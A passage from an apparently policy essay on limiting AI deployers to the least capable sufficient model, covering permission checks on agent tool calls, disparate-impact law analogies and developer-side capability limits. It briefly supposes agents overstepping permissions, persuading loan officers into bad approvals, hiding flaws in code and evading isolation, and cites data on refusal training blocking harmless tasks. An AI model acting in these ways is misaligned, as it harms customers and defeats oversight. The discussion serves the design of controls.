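- No linked agents can combine an approval with the access it unlocks, or reach across areas that the company wants to keep separate.

Parisel works through a case much like the bank's. The requesting agent's actions are at most 0.05 apart, and adding the deciding agent's actions raises the maximum to 0.22. Both are below the limit of 0.5, and the company has authorised the link. The pair still fails the last condition because the requester can influence a decision that gives it access.

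Parisel tests the theory only on an invented company. The distance measure also doesn't account for what an agent does to a resource, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero. And because the analysis is based on what agents could do together, whether or not they would, it may flag many harmless arrangements. It would be most useful to a bank for deciding which links need a human check.

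### Whether the model can keep its abilities

If permissions can hold an agent to its task, there may be no need to choose a weaker model. Li and Zhao make an argument of this kind. They say that harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so developers can train a model to recognise and refuse it. Whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised. The same command to delete a customer's record may be right on one day and wrong on another. If A is the authority that the user granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, the action stays within bounds when

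> auth(a) ⊆ A,

meaning that everything the action uses is part of what the user granted. According to Li and Zhao, the text a model reads doesn't contain A, so training can't teach the model to respect it. A program that checks each tool call can hold a record of A. It can then allow the call, narrow it or refer it to a person.

They add that training a model to refuse can make it perform worse. In their earlier experiments, models trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. If the outside check keeps the agent safe, developers could drop this training and recover the lost performance.

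Training can teach a model some restraint. Yang and colleagues more than halved over-privileged choices this way, and Parkinson and colleagues reduced them by adding information about privilege to the text the model reads. Neither measure eliminated overreach across the models tested, so there is still a case for an outside check.

The model's abilities still matter. An outside check works only if people set it up correctly. When a limit fails, as the isolation did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the damage depends on what the model can do.

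### When the permitted actions are broad

Even a limit that works perfectly may allow a great deal. One condition in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* replaced all of a coding agent's usual tools with a single tool for running code. Code can read, search and change files, so the agent could still do most of what its usual tools had allowed. An auditor who only counted tools would overestimate how much the agent had been restricted.

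An isolated environment can limit which files and networks the code reaches while the agent runs it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also recommends giving agents a short-lived credential for each operation, so that a leaked one soon stops working. These limits no longer apply once the program leaves the environment. Suppose an agent may edit the code of a bank's payment system but can't move money. The bank later runs that code with full authority over payments, so a flaw in it could send money to the wrong account even though the agent never exceeded its permissions. Someone has to read or test the code to find the flaw.

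Persuasion raises the same problem. An assistant that can only send messages to loan officers can't approve a loan, but it might persuade an officer to use their own authority to approve a bad one. The bank could add its employees to Parisel's map, which would show where a second opinion is worth requiring. It could also limit whom the assistant contacts and how often. But the assistant needs the same permission to give good advice as bad advice, so permission settings can't block only the bad advice.

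In both cases, the harm lies in what the agent writes. Li and Zhao accept that some safety properties belong in the model for this reason, and they list which ones as an open problem. The shop could use the payment limits to calculate the most it could lose through the refund assistant. A bank can't do this for code or advice, because the loss depends on how subtle the agent's errors or deceptions are and how well people check its work. A weaker model might be less able to hide a flaw or persuade an officer, but it would probably also make more ordinary mistakes. The bank would have to compare the models on that work, with its usual reviewers checking the results.

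## Turning the rule into an obligation that can be checked

So far, the bank and the shop have followed the least-capable-model rule by choice. If a government or an insurer required it, people would have to search for a weaker model, prove whether one suffices, and check the proof. US discrimination law has long dealt with a similar problem. A company can be liable for a decision method that disadvantages one group if an equally effective, less discriminatory method exists. The least-capable-model rule raises almost the same question, which is whether a less capable model would suffice.

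### The less discriminatory alternative

This test belongs to the disparate-impact doctrine, which covers decisions about credit, housing and employment. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, a 2025 conference paper, describe how a case proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a company's method gives groups opportunities at different rates. For example, a bank might approve more men than women.
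2. The company argues that the method is a business necessity. If the method is an algorithm, the company often says that it needs the highest possible accuracy and can't get it without the disparity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another method meets the business need with less disparity.

If "necessity" means the highest accuracy available, an alternative that loses even a tenth of a point fails, just as every weaker model fails when u₀ is the strongest model's score. Rashomon sets weaken the company's argument, because many models usually come close to the highest accuracy and some of them probably treat the groups more equally. Black and colleagues, in legal work that Dai and colleagues build on, therefore suggest that companies should have to search for such a model before deployment. Under the usual reading of the law, companies search only because they fear that someone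 else will find the alternative first. Some companies do search, mostly financial institutions, but practice is uneven.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, traces this to an April 2025 executive order. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", which had been in the equal credit regulation since 1977, effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. In October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,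 2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had ended its disparate-impact enforcement by August.

The doctrine survives where court precedent or a statute supports it, not just an agency's regulations. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations, but Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that court precedent still recognises such claims under the Fair Housing Act. For employment, Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. A duty to use weaker models would be similarly easy to reverse if it existed only in an agency's regulations.

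### How researchers search for an alternative

Dai and colleagues start from the most accurate classifier possible, which approves a borrower whose probability of repaying, p, is above 50%. Reversing one decision adds |2p − 1| mistakes on average. For N borrowers, then,

> accuracy after the reversals = highest accuracy − (1/N) Σ |2pᵢ − 1|,

where the sum covers the borrowers whose decisions change.

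Suppose the bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups and approves 60 from one and 50 from the other. It can equalise the rates by refusing five more people in the first group and approving five more in the second. If the five it now refuses each have a 52% chance of repaying and the five it now approves each have a 48% chance, each reversal adds 0.04 expected mistakes. The ten together add 0.4, which lowers accuracy across the 200 applicants by 0.2 percentage points. If the chances were 90% and 10% instead, the loss would be four points. The search therefore reverses the most borderline decisions first and stops when the gap closes or the accuracy loss reaches the tolerance.

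Dai and colleagues tried this on three datasets. On two of them, one on German borrowers and one on health, it removed the whole gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. On the third, called Adult, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points, which they consider acceptable based on case studies of such searches.

Models chosen for accuracy alone did much worse. With a tolerance of two points on the German data, a company that drew 40 good models at random and kept the fairest could expect to remove about 46% of the gap. On the health data, random draws from all possible models achieved little, though draws from linear models did better. Similarly, under the least-capable-model rule, a company that looks only at performance is unlikely to end up with the weakest sufficient model by luck.

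These results overstate what a bank could achieve. Dai and colleagues count every possible combination of approvals and refusals as a model, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models for the 1,000 German borrowers, but the bank can use only models that some training method produces. The most effective search also uses each applicant's group to decide whose result to reverse, and legal scholars disagree about whether the law permits that.

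Singh and Castillo searched among scorecards that a prison could use. Their program first finds an accurate scorecard, then searches those that are nearly as accurate for the one with the smallest gap in error rates between groups. The optimisation software either proves that its scorecard is the best or gives a limit on how much better another could be. A company could show such a result to a court or a regulator. No equivalent exists for language models, which lack a defined hypothesis space.

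The search also needed reliable records of who had reoffended. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal definition of reoffending, had sentencing specialists correct samples of its output, and repeated this until the program's labels matched the specialists'. This produced about 17,500 labelled releases, 17 times as many as the existing tool was trained on. A bank already knows which of its past borrowers defaulted, so its search would cost less.

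### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a sufficient model must have a true error rate below 2%, and the shop tests a weaker model for its refund assistant on 1,000 requests.

| Errors in 1,000 requests | What the shop can conclude with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | The weaker model suffices |
| 13 to 28 | Neither |
| 29 or more | The weaker model doesn't suffice |

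After 20 errors, the shop can keep its strong model if a regulator has to prove that the weaker one suffices, but it must switch or pay for a larger test if the shop has to prove that the weaker one doesn't. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% is good enough, but its test result would fall in the middle row about 73% of the time.

Discrimination law leaves the last step to the plaintiff. That would work badly for the least-capable-model rule, because an outsider doesn't have the shop's requests or its estimates of what errors cost. A plaintiff in a lending case can start from a visible disparity, but surplus capability may have no visible effect until something goes wrong. The shop would also have a reason not to search for a less capable model, since a record of a suitable one that it declined to use would help anyone who sued.

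It therefore makes more sense for the deployer to search for a weaker model that suffices and to bear the burden of proof. But the deployer can't prove that no such model exists, only that each model on a list failed. A fair version of the duty would let a regulator add a model to the list, and the deployer would then have to test it.

Most of the work would be grading. If two employees each spend three minutes deciding the right outcome of each of 1,000 past refunds, they need 100 hours between them. The shop can then compare any number of models against the same answers. Testing models that write letters or summaries takes more work, because someone has to read what each model wrote. For a task with tabular data, the bank can run several kinds of algorithm on records it already has, often in minutes.

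### A record that someone could check

A checkable version of the rule would require the deployer to keep a record of its search. The example below is for the shop's refund assistant.

| Entry | What the shop writes | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Check refund requests against orders and the returns policy, then pay or refuse | Whether the logs show other uses |
| Performance floor | 98% right, with large wrongful payments on fewer than 0.2% of requests | Whether the shop's accounts support the figures, and whether it set them before testing |
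| Models tried | A, B and C, from weakest to strongest on a named public index, with versions, prompts and tools | Whether the list leaves out a weaker model that was on sale |
| Results on 1,500 requests | A: 52 errors. B: 14 errors, 8 of them large payments. C: 13 errors, none large | Whether the results hold on a new sample |
| Reasons for rejecting weaker models | A makes too many errors. B makes too many large payments | Whether a test result supports each reason |
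| Retest date | In six months, or when the model, prompt, tools or returns policy changes | Whether the shop retested on time |

The shop can use model C. Model B was almost as accurate, but its errors were more expensive. The record should also allow the shop to reject a weaker model that cheats more often or exceeds its permissions, since it may do more harm. The retest date matters because a small model released next spring may pass a test that model A failed, and because a provider may change or withdraw a model the shop relies on.

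The performance floor is the easiest entry to manipulate. The shop's 2% limit depends on its estimate that an average error costs $50. If the shop claimed $200 instead, it could tolerate errors on only 0.5% of requests, and perhaps only the strongest model would pass. An inspector could compare the claim with the shop's losses on past refunds.

Inspectors would need time and skill to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate advanced models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the models anyway, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. That framework concerns roughly five developers, whereas a rule for deployers could cover many thousands of companies,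 so a regulator could realistically inspect only a random sample of records. It could also limit the duty to systems that can do serious damage, such as those that move money.

### Objections to the obligation

A deployer can choose only among the models on offer, and the rule applies only to those. If developers sell nothing between a small model that fails and a very strong one that passes, the deployer complies by using the strong one, even though it is more capable than the task requires. This limits what the rule can achieve. A bank with tabular data has more control because it can build its own scorecard.

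Competition also gives developers a reason to keep surplus capability. A customer choosing between two similarly priced assistants may prefer the one that can handle unexpected tasks later, so a developer that removes abilities risks losing that customer. But weaker models are often much cheaper, so a company with a fixed, repetitive task already has a reason to use one. The duty would make the most difference where the strong model is cheap or one subscription covers everything, because a buyer there saves little by choosing a weaker model. Applying the duty to every domestic company would remove the disadvantage of complying first, but foreign competitors could still offer more capable models.

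Defenders may need strong models even when nobody else does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models, and a rule for law-abiding companies won't stop them. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, while the older K3 solved 33%. If attackers had K3.1 Pro and a bank's security team had K3, then out of every 100 flaws like those in the tasks, the attackers could exploit at least 48 that the team's model couldn't.

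The rule can accommodate security work, because sufficiency depends on the task. A security team's performance floor should reflect what attackers can do, and it should rise when they get better tools. The rule would then let the team use a very strong model. But it would limit capability least where surplus hacking ability is most dangerous, so the team would have to rely on permissions and monitoring. Allowing stronger models for defence also gives every company a reason to describe its work as defence, so an inspector should compare the stated task with the logs.

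Maintaining one strong model may be easier than maintaining many weak ones. A bank that uses one model for ten tasks has to repeat ten tests whenever the model changes, because each task has its own floor. If every model changes once a year, the bank runs ten tests a year whether it uses one model or a separate model for each task. The extra work of using ten models comes from separate contracts, security reviews and sets of instructions. But a fault in the single model can disrupt all ten tasks at once. The bank could reasonably list maintenance as a reason for rejecting weaker models if it gave a figure for the extra work. Without a figure, almost any company could use this reason to avoid the duty.

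### Rules aimed at developers

A government could instead regulate the few companies that train the strongest models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees problems with both approaches. Rules about uses can be at least as burdensome as rules about models, and may discourage companies from adopting AI. Rules about models are poorly targeted, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. For the same reason, the shop's record has to list prompts and tools as well as the model's name.

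A note from the research group Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and aim at dangerous abilities. The main such ability is automating AI research and chip design because, according to the note, progress is likely to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that work. Engineered pathogens are another concern. Companies could still train very large models for purposes such as cancer screening or forecasting, and governments could subsidise the most helpful ones.

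The note suggests two ways to apply the limit. Companies could be required to get permission for every training run above the threshold and to accept oversight. Or large runs could be legal without permission, but producing a model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research would be a crime. According to the note, the first is more restrictive and the second is riskier. Only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

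It is hard to say exactly which models would exceed the limits. The note compares this to fraud, which is illegal although no law can list every form it takes. The comparison is imperfect, because fraud generally requires intent and a model can gain an ability that nobody meant to teach it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with hacking. AI research also depends heavily on programming, so a limit on a model's ability in one may be difficult to enforce without weakening its ability in the other. The note itself warns that the limits might miss a dangerous capability, and that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it had a forbidden one.

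The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives released in December 2026, would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help CAISI check compliance. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

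These proposals and the least-capable-model rule limit different things.

| | Least-capable-model rule | Forethought's proposal | Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that deploy models | Developers above a computation threshold | Developers of frontier models |
| What an inspector compares | The model's performance and the task's requirement | The model's abilities and the forbidden ones | The developer's newer and older models, or the resources behind them |
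| May the shop use the strongest legal model for refunds? | Only if no weaker one suffices | Yes | Yes |
| May a company use a dangerous ability that its task requires? | Yes | Not if it is a forbidden one | Yes, if growth stays within the limits |

Suppose CAISI let a developer's best model gain at most ten points a year on an index, and the model now scores 65. The developer could release models scoring 75 next year and 85 the year after. If refunds need a score of only 36, the shop's surplus capability would keep growing, though more slowly. Forethought's limit would leave the shop with a model that can't automate AI research but may have hundreds of other abilities that refunds don't need.

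Growth limits could still make a duty on deployers easier to meet. The shop's record becomes outdated as new models appear, and so does a security team's estimate of what attackers can do. If models improved more slowly, the shop and the security team could wait longer before retesting.
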